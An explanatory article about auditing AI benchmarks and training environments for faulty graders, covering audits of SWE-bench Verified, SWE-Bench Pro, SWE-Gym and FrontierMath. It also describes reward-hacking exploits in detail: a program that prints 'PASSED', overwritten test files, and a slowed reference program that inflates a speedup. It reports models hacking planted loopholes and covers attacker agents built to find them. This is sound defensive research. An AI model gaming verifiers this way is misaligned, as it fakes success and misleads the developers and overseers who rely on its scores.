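# How AI evaluation and training environments are audited for grader bugs and reward hacking

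## What is an evaluation environment, and how can its grader fail?

An evaluation environment is a package containing a task for an AI agent and a program that decides whether the agent completed it. This program is the verifier, which many authors call the grader. An agent here is a language model that works through many steps on its own, running commands, editing files or operating software. Developers group environments into benchmarks and publish the share of tasks an agent passes (its pass rate) as its score. They also train models in environments, where the model receives a reward for passing. When the verifier is wrong, the benchmark score misrepresents the agent's ability, and training rewards the wrong behaviour. An audit looks for such errors in the verifier and the rest of the package.

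Most published audits concern coding tasks and terminal tasks, in which the agent works by typing commands. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, automatic grading suits software because a program can run the code and check whether it passes its tests.

### The parts of one coding task

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent can write a sorting function. The instruction asks for a function `sort_list` that takes a list of numbers and returns them in ascending order. The developer prepares a container, a sealed and reproducible copy of a computer's software, with Python installed and an empty project folder. The developer also writes a reference solution that is known to work. For tasks on existing code, this is usually a "gold patch", a file of changes that fixes the problem. Finally, the developer adds hidden tests, which the agent cannot see, to run on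 its work after it finishes.

Another program, the harness, connects these parts. It starts the container, passes the instruction to the agent, records everything the agent does (the trajectory), collects the finished work and calls the verifier, which runs the hidden tests and returns a verdict. *Meta-Task* (2026) describes a typical package, in which each part is a file or folder: an instruction, a recipe for building the container, a script with the reference solution, and a test script that writes 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

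Such a verifier grades the state the agent leaves behind. An agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database.

Many coding benchmarks take their tasks from real projects. SWE-bench, the model for most of them, uses resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An attempt must pass two groups of tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the fix is in, so they show whether the agent solved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they show whether the agent broke something else.

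The same package can provide rewards for reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task repeatedly, and training makes the behaviour that led to a score of 1 more likely. *Meta-Task* builds its packages for this purpose. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which presents Scale AI's benchmark of long coding tasks, cites earlier work that used SWE-bench-style tasks for both training and evaluation. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) points out that training on such rewards can carry the verifier's errors into the model.

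### A valid task and its two errors

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, defines a valid task as one whose verifier accepts any solution that satisfies the instruction and rejects everything else. A verifier can fail by rejecting correct work (a false rejection) or by accepting work that is wrong, incomplete or copied (a false pass).

One small verifier can commit both errors. Give the sorting task two hidden tests:

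- `sort_list([3, 1, 2])` returns `[1, 2, 3]`.
- After the function has run on the list `[5, 4]`, that original list still reads `[5, 4]`.

The developer added the second test because the reference solution builds a new list and leaves the original unchanged, but the instruction doesn't require this. An agent that sorts the original list in place and returns it follows the instruction but fails the test. A function that ignores its input and always returns `[1, 2, 3]` passes both tests, because that happens to be the output the first test expects and the function never changes the original list. A false pass can also come from an honest mistake. A function that sorts correctly but drops repeated numbers passes because neither test contains a repeat.

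Real cases are similar. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench task based on an issue report that the scikit-learn library ignores a parameter called `copy`. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words that the project's developers settled on in a discussion the agent cannot read, so the test can reject a working fix. Dan and colleagues describe the opposite failure in a task to add a cache to a program called flipt. The tests covered only the error paths, so a read function that always returns "false" and a write function that does nothing would pass.

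The definition depends on the phrase "satisfies the instruction". If competent readers disagree about what the instruction requires, the boundary of *S* is unclear and neither error is well defined. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay on designing tasks for the benchmark Terminal-Bench, offers a rough test. Two experts read the task description and each writes a verifier. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one verifier also passes the other.

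Even when a task's instruction and verifier clearly disagree, it may be unclear which one to correct. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) flags a task whose instruction requires a C program that uses several named system mechanisms. The verifier checks only a process name, the existence of output files and some totals, so a program in another language could pass. That would be a false pass under the definition above. But Bercovich holds that verifiers should grade outcomes and not restrict the method unless the restriction prevents cheating. On that view, it would be better to shorten the instruction.

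### Where faults arise

The sorting task can go wrong in any of five places.

| Place | A possible fault | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The word "ascending" is missing, while the tests require it | False rejection |
| Setting | The container has no working copy of Python | False rejection |
| Verifier | No test contains a repeated number | False pass |
| Harness | The harness records a crashed test run as a pass | False pass |
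| Answer key | The developer typed `[1, 3, 2]` as the expected result | False rejection, and a false pass for any function that returns the wrong list |

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser division into instruction, environment and evaluation. Its evaluation class covers both brittle tests and wrong answer keys. The finer split is useful because repairs differ in how many tasks they affect. A wrong expected value spoils one task, while a fault in a shared harness can affect every task that runs on it.

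Faults in the instruction are often omissions. Anthropic mentions Terminal-Bench tasks that required a script without specifying its file path, although the tests checked only one particular path. An instruction can also contradict its verifier. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found that several of its own tasks set agents the goal of reaching a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it.

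An agent can fail a task because the setting lacks something the task requires. Wang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to inspect a project's history with the tool git in a container without git. Settings can also stop working over time. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, had broken because live websites had changed since its release. This lowered one agent's measured performance on those tasks by 28 percentage points. Leftover material can instead raise scores. Anthropic observed its model Claude gaining an advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the git history of previous attempts.

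A verifier can reject correct work because it demands too much precision, or accept flawed work because it leaves something unchecked. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on the benchmark and later 95%, but the grader alone does not explain the increase, because the later run also had clearer instructions and a less restrictive agent set-up. Missing checks are harder to notice when an agent does everything the task requires and then something more. A verifier that checks only the requested values cannot detect damage elsewhere. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* audited five task templates in which repeating a write changes the data, all from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use. The tests for two of the five accepted duplicate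 writes.

Small bookkeeping errors in the harness can make a grader fail. Dan and colleagues found that SWE-Bench Pro's code for reading test reports had assigned tests to the wrong file and dropped failures, which affected 47 tasks. The original harness also ran the verifier in the same container the agent had just used. A scripted agent received full marks without changing any project code, by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". Answer keys can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute over a quarter of the issues in mathematics and science benchmarks to the evaluation set-up, which includes wrong reference answers. An AI auditor classified the issues by reading the tasks without running them.

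*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a preprint in which Scale AI and Reflection AI review Scale AI's own benchmark, gives the most detailed count of faults by type. The companies repaired or retired 480 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Of these, 403 fall into categories that make correct solutions fail, 56 fall into categories that make a task easier than intended or let an incomplete solution pass, and 21 had no confirmed defect. A task counted as repaired if any of its own files had changed, so some of the 480 edits and removals may never have altered a verdict. One of the audits examined only failed runs, which cannot include false passes, so the count probably overrepresents false rejections.

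### Hackable tasks and models that hack

Reward hacking means getting a pass or a high reward without doing what the task intends. If a model writes the function that always returns `[1, 2, 3]` to satisfy the tests, that is reward hacking. The environment creates the opportunity, so a task is hackable once an auditor has shown at least one false pass on it, even if no model has ever exploited it. Bercovich treats a single hacking trajectory as one instance and wants the auditor to explain what in the tests, the setting or the harness made it possible.

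Hacking is a behaviour of the model, and it can change while the environment stays fixed. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports experiments with five models in text games that contain deliberate loopholes. Most models hacked more in harder games, and instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) kept the instructions, settings and verifiers of the original Terminal-Bench tasks and varied how much the system prompt, a standing message to the model, disclosed about a planted vulnerability. Most models hacked less as the prompt disclosed more.

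A low hack rate is therefore weak evidence that an environment is sound, because the next model, or the same model under another prompt, may use a loophole that went unused in earlier runs. But not every pass on a hackable task is suspect, since most agents given the sorting task would actually sort.

### The minimal checks

Before releasing a task, environment builders commonly check that the reference solution passes and an empty attempt fails. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating terminal tasks, runs the verifier once in an untouched container, where the reward must be 0, and once after the reference solution has run, where it must be 1. A task that fails either check goes back for repair, for at most five rounds. *MEnvAgent* (2026) applies the same rule to bug fixes by requiring the tests to fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected code.

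A third check is to run the tests repeatedly, because some are "flaky" and give different results on identical work. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found flaky tests in 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and these tests occasionally failed even the reference solution. The benchmark SWE-bench-Live runs the fixed code three times in fresh containers, according to *MemDev-Bench* (2026), while Bercovich suggests rerunning a verifier hundreds of times. If a test wrongly fails one run in 20, the probability that three runs all pass and miss the fault is 0.95³, or about 86%. With a hundred runs, it is less than 1%.

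All three checks are necessary. A reference solution that fails points to a wrong answer key, a broken setting or a faulty verifier, and an empty attempt that passes shows that a pass means little. But the sorting task passes all three checks and still has both the false rejection and the false pass. Its reference solution passes both tests, an empty file fails the first, and a thousand repetitions give the same verdicts. The checks establish that one member of *S* is in *A*, that one non-member of *S* is outside *A*, and that the verdicts are stable. They give no information about any other solution.

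The reference solution is also unusually likely to pass a faulty grader. Bercovich traces many over-strict verifiers to authors who wrote the tests around their own answer, so that both share the same unstated assumptions. Running the reference solution repeatedly can miss faults too. Two of the flaky problems in *Large Language Monkeys* involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions happen to sort the items, so they pass every time and rerunning them would never expose the problem. Some of the models' solutions leave the items unsorted and pass only when they happen to come out in the expected order.

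Many flaws can remain in a benchmark after it has been checked, as SWE-Bench Pro shows. Deng and colleagues ran the reference solutions several times, dropped every problem with inconsistent results, and had people check each test for relevance and breadth. The 480 repairs and removals came after these checks.

*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional engineering software, adds the checks that the sorting task lacks. Where a task has several valid solutions, alternative solutions must also pass, and deliberately flawed submissions must fail. The task authors label each submission before the verifier runs, and a second person reviews the labels. In the reported audit, the verifiers accepted all 85 alternative solutions and rejected all the flawed submissions. In the sorting task, testing an in-place sort and a constant function would have revealed both errors, but this method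 depends on someone thinking of those test cases.

### From human screening to a checklist

In 2024, in the first large effort to clean up a coding benchmark, OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers read each task and rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue description was and how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3, or with another major flaw. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in total. It assembled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

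One severe rating out of three was enough to remove a task, so the 68.3% overstates the share that was broken, and OpenAI called the filter probably overzealous. Still, the score of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, more than doubled, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose within individual bands of difficulty, so the filter did not merely favour easy tasks.

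Both rating questions concerned false rejection, so a free comment field was the only place to report tests that were too easy to satisfy. Some false passes survived the screening. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of each project's available tests on patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, which used only a few test files for grading. Some patches failed tests that the reference fix passed. One of them changed how a program encodes data, and the program's existing decoder could not read the result. Some tests that reject correct solutions also survived the screening, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) acknowledges.

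In July 2025 Zhu and colleagues turned findings like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has three parts. One covers outcome validity, which holds when a positive verdict means that the agent completed the task. This is close to the condition *A* = *S*. Another covers task validity, which holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The third covers honest reporting of the limits that remain.

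An example from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, supports treating task validity as a separate notion. Some of its airline tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passed 38% of the airline tasks and outscored an agent that ran on GPT-4o. The database check worked as its designers intended, but passing it was not evidence of ability.

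Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. They scored each item one or zero, so the totals show how common the faults were but give only limited information about how serious they were. Their experiments measure seriousness better. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any tasks.

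The checklist also includes the minimal checks, with items on automatic reference solvers and flaky tests, and advice to investigate surprising results from trial runs. That advice helped with CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. In mock runs, one type of attack passed so consistently that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug. They found that agents could contact the target server directly instead of making the application do it. Closing that route cut the agents' success rate by 10%. Benchmark builders still use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, goes through the checklist's three parts in an appendix and names the lack of a human baseline as its own main gap.

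## How do auditors find tasks that reject correct work?

To prove a false rejection, an auditor needs a correct solution that the verifier rejects. The reference solution can't be used, because environment builders have already confirmed that it passes. Auditors therefore usually collect failed attempts by strong models, some of which turn out to be correct, and check whether the model or the task was at fault.

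### Starting from failed attempts

Suppose the log shows that an in-place sort failed the sorting task's second hidden test. The auditor rereads the instruction, finds nothing that rules out sorting in place, and attributes the failure to the task. If the function had returned the numbers in descending order, the auditor would have attributed the failure to the model. In both cases the auditor compares the attempt with the instruction, because comparing it with the reference solution would repeat the verifier's mistake.

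Dan and colleagues automated this comparison in their review of SWE-Bench Pro. They ran four combinations of model and agent software on every task. For each run, an LLM judge (a language model that gives a verdict without running anything) read the trajectory, the submitted patch, the verifier's log and the tests, and attributed any failure to the model or to the task. The judge flagged a task when the verifier rejected a patch that fitted a reasonable reading of the instruction. In a task from the security scanner vuls, two of the four agents followed an instruction to fall back on the name of an application's folder, and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample", because the reference patch removes the ".app" ending, which the instruction didn't mention.

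This method works better with strong models. A weak model fails most tasks through its own mistakes, so an auditor has to read many failures to find one faulty task. Dan and colleagues observe that as agents improve, faulty tasks cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

But reviewing failures misses a task if every attempt happens to meet the hidden requirement. Dan and colleagues therefore also had an LLM agent compare each task's instruction with its tests and reference patch, whether or not any model had failed the task. This comparison flagged 161 tasks and the review of failures flagged 54, with only 15 tasks in common. The results differ partly because the agent also looked for faults that make a task too easy, such as instructions that give away the solution.

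### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. When a reviewer reported a problem, another team checked it.

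OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). Of the 138, 35.5% had tests that enforced a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests of behaviour missing from the description, and 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. In its summary, OpenAI describes all 82 tasks as having tests that reject correct work, but only the first two categories, which total 54.3%, clearly fit that description.

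The figure does not apply to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model had trouble with them, so faulty tasks were likely to be overrepresented. The 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16.4% of the full benchmark is faulty, but the share could be higher because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks.

Some of those 362 could also have unfair tests, because a model can pass an unfair test if the original fix was in its training data. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. An auditor who looked only at failures would have had no reason to examine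 that run.

Two further tasks show what the engineers found. The first comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagram tool show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The original developers did this partly by writing a new function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden test file imports by name but the task description never mentions. If an agent adds the feature but gives its function another name, Python cannot load the test file, and the attempt fails before any test has examined the diagrams.

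The second comes from the mathematics library SymPy and concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form *xⁿ = a* mod *p*. The description reports only that the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The original developers fixed two other issues in the same change, and the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the unreported issues.

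### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the audit of the 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time OpenAI screened every task before choosing which ones to review closely.

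An automatic filter examined each task's instruction and tests, together with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two separate ways.

In one review, OpenAI assigned investigator agents built on Codex, its coding agent, to each flagged task. The agents could use the project's code and working environment to run tests, inspect files and look for patterns in the failed attempts. OpenAI ran several independent investigations of each task. A researcher then read the summaries, made the final judgment and labelled the faults. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

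In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. OpenAI first trained them on the benchmark's goals, the types of fault and the borderline cases. Each engineer judged the task from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automatic analysis, which reduced the risk of simply agreeing with it. The engineers labelled each task, rated its severity and escalated disagreements. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

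OpenAI's published estimate of about 30% lies between the two results. Both results are percentages of all 731 tasks, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among those 445 are missing from both counts.

OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four categories. The last column of the table gives a version of each for the sorting task.

| Category | What is wrong | Usual error | In the sorting task |
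|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details of the implementation that the instruction does not specify | False rejection | The tests call a helper function named `merge_halves` |
| Underspecified prompt | The instruction omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer | False rejection | The tests require a particular error message for lists that contain text |
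| Misleading prompt | The instruction contradicts the tests or points to the wrong behaviour | False rejection | The instruction asks for ascending order and the tests check for descending order |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False pass | The only test uses the list `[3, 1, 2]` |

Low-coverage tests can let incorrect work pass, while the other three faults can make correct work fail, so the 30% estimate doesn't measure how many tasks reject correct work. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review chose it for 4.1%. If each broken task counts only under its main fault, subtracting these shares from each review's total leaves 24.7% and 23.3%, or roughly a quarter of the benchmark, with mainly faults that can make correct work fail.

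In OpenAI's worked example, the instruction and the hidden test differ by a single space. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* identifies the example's source as the OpenLibrary project. The agent must write a function, `TocEntry.to_markdown()`, that turns an entry in a book's table of contents into a line of text, with vertical bars between the fields. The instruction specifies that exact spacing matters and includes examples. In the example for a chapter called "Chapter 1" on page 1, the line begins with one space followed by a bar, but the hidden test compares the function's output with a line that begins with two spaces. An agent that copies the example exactly therefore fails, even if the rest of its code is correct.

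The auditor can settle this case by counting characters because the requirement in the instruction is precise. If the requirement had been only "a readable line", the auditor would have had to decide whether an agent could work out the spacing from elsewhere in the project.

### Why tests from pull requests are often too strict

SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro take their hidden tests from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Developers often include tests with a pull request, and these only have to confirm that the particular change works. The pylint developers could reasonably import `get_annotation` by name in their test because it already existed in their own change. That import became unfair once a benchmark used it to grade people and models who had never seen the change. OpenAI notes that developers also work out many details in long discussions, so the issue,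 the final code and the tests don't always form a self-contained task.

Tests can also preserve a bug. *swe bench pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post auditing 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, describes a task from the program flipt in which the developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". One hidden test applies the operator to the value 3 and the list `[5, 3.14159, 4]`. Since 3 is not in the list, the correct answer is true, but the test passes only if the result is false. The project later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark kept the original tests. Checking the reference solution cannot reveal this kind of fault, because that solution contains the same bug.

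SWE-Bench Pro added written requirements and interface descriptions to each issue because borrowed tests could be unfair, but many gaps remained. Dan and colleagues judged that 141 of the 731 tasks had tests that depended on behaviour, names or files the instruction never states. They repaired 119, mostly by adding a short statement of an exact value, a piece of text, an ordering or the form of a function call, and discarded the other 22.

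The LessWrong audit also reports the reverse problem, in which written requirements include implementation details that no test checks. In many of its 100 tasks, the tests barely checked the requested feature. Weak tests were easier to notice because the tasks were a random sample rather than a collection of failures. The audit relied at least partly on Claude's analysis of the tasks, and its examples are more informative than its ranking of how common each fault is.

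### Missing requirements and details in nearby code

An instruction can leave out a requirement and still be fair if the surrounding code implies it. If the sorting function belongs to a project with ten other list functions, all of which return a new list and leave the original unchanged, a careful programmer would follow that convention, and a hidden test could reasonably enforce it. The same test would be unfair in an empty project folder, where there is no convention to follow.

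OpenAI gave its investigator agents access to the project's code because nearby code and the project's conventions often resolve an apparent ambiguity. An auditor who reads only the instruction and the tests will report too many missing requirements. OpenAI counts a prompt as underspecified only if the missing requirement cannot reasonably be inferred.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, apply a similar rule to SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents. They count an assertion (a single check inside a test) as faulty if passing it requires information that neither the instruction nor the project's code provides. An assertion that relies on a naming convention is not faulty if an agent could learn the convention from the code.

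To apply this rule, Zhang and colleagues had a program collect evidence from the code as it stood before the fix, including the code that the reference solution changes, the functions that call it and similar code elsewhere in the project. For every name that appears in the tests or the reference solution but not in the issue, the program also recorded whether the name already existed in the project. That last check would be decisive in the pylint task, because the developers created `get_annotation` as part of their fix and an agent could not have found it even by reading the entire project.

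Exact wording is a common borderline case. One SWE-Gym task, from the data library pandas, requires a warning when programmers use an outdated form of input. The issue does not specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the original developers' text word for word. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the original sentence, and four of the others failed only because of this test. An auditor who took the two passes as proof that the task was fair would have missed the fault.

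People can still disagree about what an agent should infer. Two of the study's authors checked a sample of 45 flagged assertions without seeing the audit's verdicts. In 33 cases, both agreed that the instruction and the code didn't give enough information to infer what the assertion checks. In the other 12, at least one thought the information was there. Of 30 comparison assertions from tasks the audit had kept, one author found three that lacked this information and the other found one. The audit therefore mostly flagged the right assertions, but some of its flags rest on a stricter standard of fairness than a human reviewer might apply.

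### Writing a correct solution that fails

Auditors can have models deliberately write correct solutions that the verifier rejects, rather than wait for one to appear. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol first rated every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests, without knowing how often any model had solved the task. If either model suspected that an assertion rejected correct work, each wrote a "witness", a fix that follows the instruction but differs from the reference solution in the suspect detail.

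In the sorting task, the in-place sort would be the witness. The model runs the hidden tests on it, and anyone can rerun them to confirm that the verifier rejects the sort.

Running a witness can prove that the verifier rejects it, but deciding whether it is a reasonable solution takes judgment. In this audit, the model that wrote a witness also judged it. When the two models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's witnesses and debated the case. They debated 374 tasks, most often because their ratings differed, and 171 of those tasks were cleared as a result.

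The witnesses were otherwise close to working fixes. Of those behind the final verdicts, 98.3% passed all the tests that check existing behaviour, and 92.1% also passed every fail-to-pass test that contained no suspect assertion. The verifier is therefore unlikely to have usually rejected them for an unrelated mistake.

By this method, 1,091 of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks, or 55%, had a test that rejects correct work. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and one model upheld the other 128. About half of the verdicts involved behaviour not requested in the issue, as in the SymPy example. About a fifth each involved unspecified interfaces, exact text and arbitrary design choices. The study is a preprint. SWE-Gym never went through the kind of human screening that produced SWE-bench Verified, so the 55% rate can't be assumed to hold for screened benchmarks.

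Auditors usually start with tasks that models fail, and the results support this practice. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. However, an auditor who examined only the tasks with no passes would miss many unfair tests. OpenAI's selection was better in this respect because it also included tasks that o3 solved occasionally but not consistently.

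An auditor who suspects an assertion can use old failed attempts to measure its effect. Zhang and colleagues removed the suspect assertions from the hidden tests and ran the remaining tests on attempts that had previously failed. They could do this cleanly on 20 of the tasks that the small model sometimes solved. On those tasks, 153 of 515 failed attempts (30%) now passed, which means they had failed only because of the suspect assertions. The other 70% had other faults too, so an attempt that failed an unfair test is not necessarily correct.

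*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in less common programming languages, gives a smaller example of the same comparison. In one task, a program can receive a text description in either of two formats, called a binary and a charlist. The original tests required the program to convert a charlist into a binary before storing it, as the reference solution does, although the task description did not require this. Three patches by Claude Opus failed the original tests but passed unchanged after the benchmark's builders removed this requirement, so the tests must have caused the failures.

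### Wrong answers and flawed statements in FrontierMath

Graders can also reject correct work on tasks where there is no code to test. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a program compares the result with the stored answer. The program rejects every correct submission if the stored answer is wrong, or if it is right for the problem the writer intended but the written statement describes a slightly different one.

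Epoch tried to prevent such errors from the start by having expert mathematicians review each problem in *FrontierMath* for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). It then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about one problem in 20. It also offered bounties for reports of errors.

Failed attempts could not help auditors much at that time. No model Epoch tested could solve more than 2% of the problems, so a failure on a faulty problem looked like any other failure. By June 2026 the best model scored 87% on the corrected version of the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the set of hardest problems. At that level, checking a failure is much more likely to uncover a faulty problem.

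Epoch AI found the errors in FrontierMath with an AI-assisted review followed by a human one. A notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these flags were valid, but withheld new scores until people had finished a thorough review. It released the corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so the changes affected 42% of the problems and left 338. Tier 4 had a similar share of errors, with 19 of its 50 problems corrected or removed.

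Epoch does not separate wrong stored answers from flawed statements in its record of changes, or explain in its notices how the AI-assisted review examined a problem. Auditors do have a strong clue when several models independently reach the same answer and it differs from the stored one. The benchmark's writers aimed for answers that a model would have less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics, so such agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The models may share a mistake, so a mathematician still has to check their argument. If it is correct for the problem as written, the mathematician can compare it with the writer's own solution. If the writer's solution contains a slip, the stored answer is wrong. If that solution is also correct, but for a different reading of the problem, the statement is at fault.

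The 2024 estimate of one in 20 came from a sample of an earlier version of the benchmark, before Epoch had added all the problems. It is not directly comparable with the later figure of 42%, so the rise does not mean that the benchmark deteriorated. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on a single round of expert review, particularly for problems that can take a specialist days to solve.

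Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all the models scored higher on the corrected version, though their ranking stayed similar. The old version had therefore understated what the models could do. If all 147 faulty problems had rejected the right answer, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on it.

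## How do auditors find loopholes before a model does?

To find loopholes early, auditors ask a model to cheat. They give an attacker agent the ordinary task and instruct it to pass the verifier without doing what the task intends. When the agent passes, the auditor still has to check that its work is really wrong, because attackers sometimes solve the task properly. Auditors could instead search successful attempts for false passes, but they would then learn of a loophole only after a model had used it.

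### What the attacker can see

A blind attacker sees only the instruction and the working environment, as an ordinary agent does. A white-box attacker can also read the verifier's code, including the hidden tests, but cannot change it. In the sorting task, a white-box attacker would notice that the only sorting test uses `[3, 1, 2]` and could write a function that always returns `[1, 2, 3]`. A blind attacker would have to guess the expected list.

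Blind attacks resemble real evaluation and training, but white-box attacks uncover more. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used both in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. Their system alternates between a model that attacks a verifier and a model that repairs it. The attacker gets up to three attempts per round and can read its earlier failures to avoid repeating them. If all three attempts fail, the task counts as robust against that attacker.

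One example comes from KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The verifier calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's running time by that of the agent's program. A white-box attacker raised this ratio by slowing the reference down, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. White-box attackers used this trick twice on the task, while blind attackers never found it in 49 attempts, although they could in principle have guessed the formula.

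White-box access also let the attacker keep finding exploits for longer. In KernelBench runs that didn't share repairs between tasks, the blind attacker had run out of exploits by the second round and the white-box attacker by the eighth. Some white-box exploits may be too hard for any current blind agent to find, but Zhong and colleagues want to close them because a stronger model might find them without reading the tests.

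### Attacking a whole benchmark with BenchJack

Some loopholes lie in the grading set-up that all of a benchmark's tasks share. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool called BenchJack to look for them. BenchJack guides a coding agent (Claude Code, in the reported runs) through three stages:

1. The agent sets up the benchmark and maps how grading works, noting every point at which the verifier reads or runs something that the tested model controls.
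2. It compares this design with a list of eight flaw classes and records the location and severity of each flaw. Programs that search the code for known warning signs help with this stage.
3. It writes an exploit and keeps improving it, with the aim of passing as many tasks as possible without solving any.

The auditing agent can read all of the benchmark's code, but its exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point with a default or minimal agent, and use only information and actions that would be available to a model during a real evaluation.

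The eight classes come from a review of earlier reward-hacking incidents. The table's last column counts the audited benchmarks in which each class enabled the main exploit. Four of the ten benchmarks appear in two rows because their exploits depended on two flaws.

| Flaw class | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the verifier share an environment or a process | 4 |
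| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The verifier runs or interprets the agent's output as code | 2 |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's output can sway an LLM judge | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The verifier gives credit for expected words, whatever the rest says | 1 |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The verifier checks something easier than the task | 1 |
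| Trusting untrusted output | The verifier relies on a signal, such as a test report, that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers it does not need, such as open internet access | 0 |

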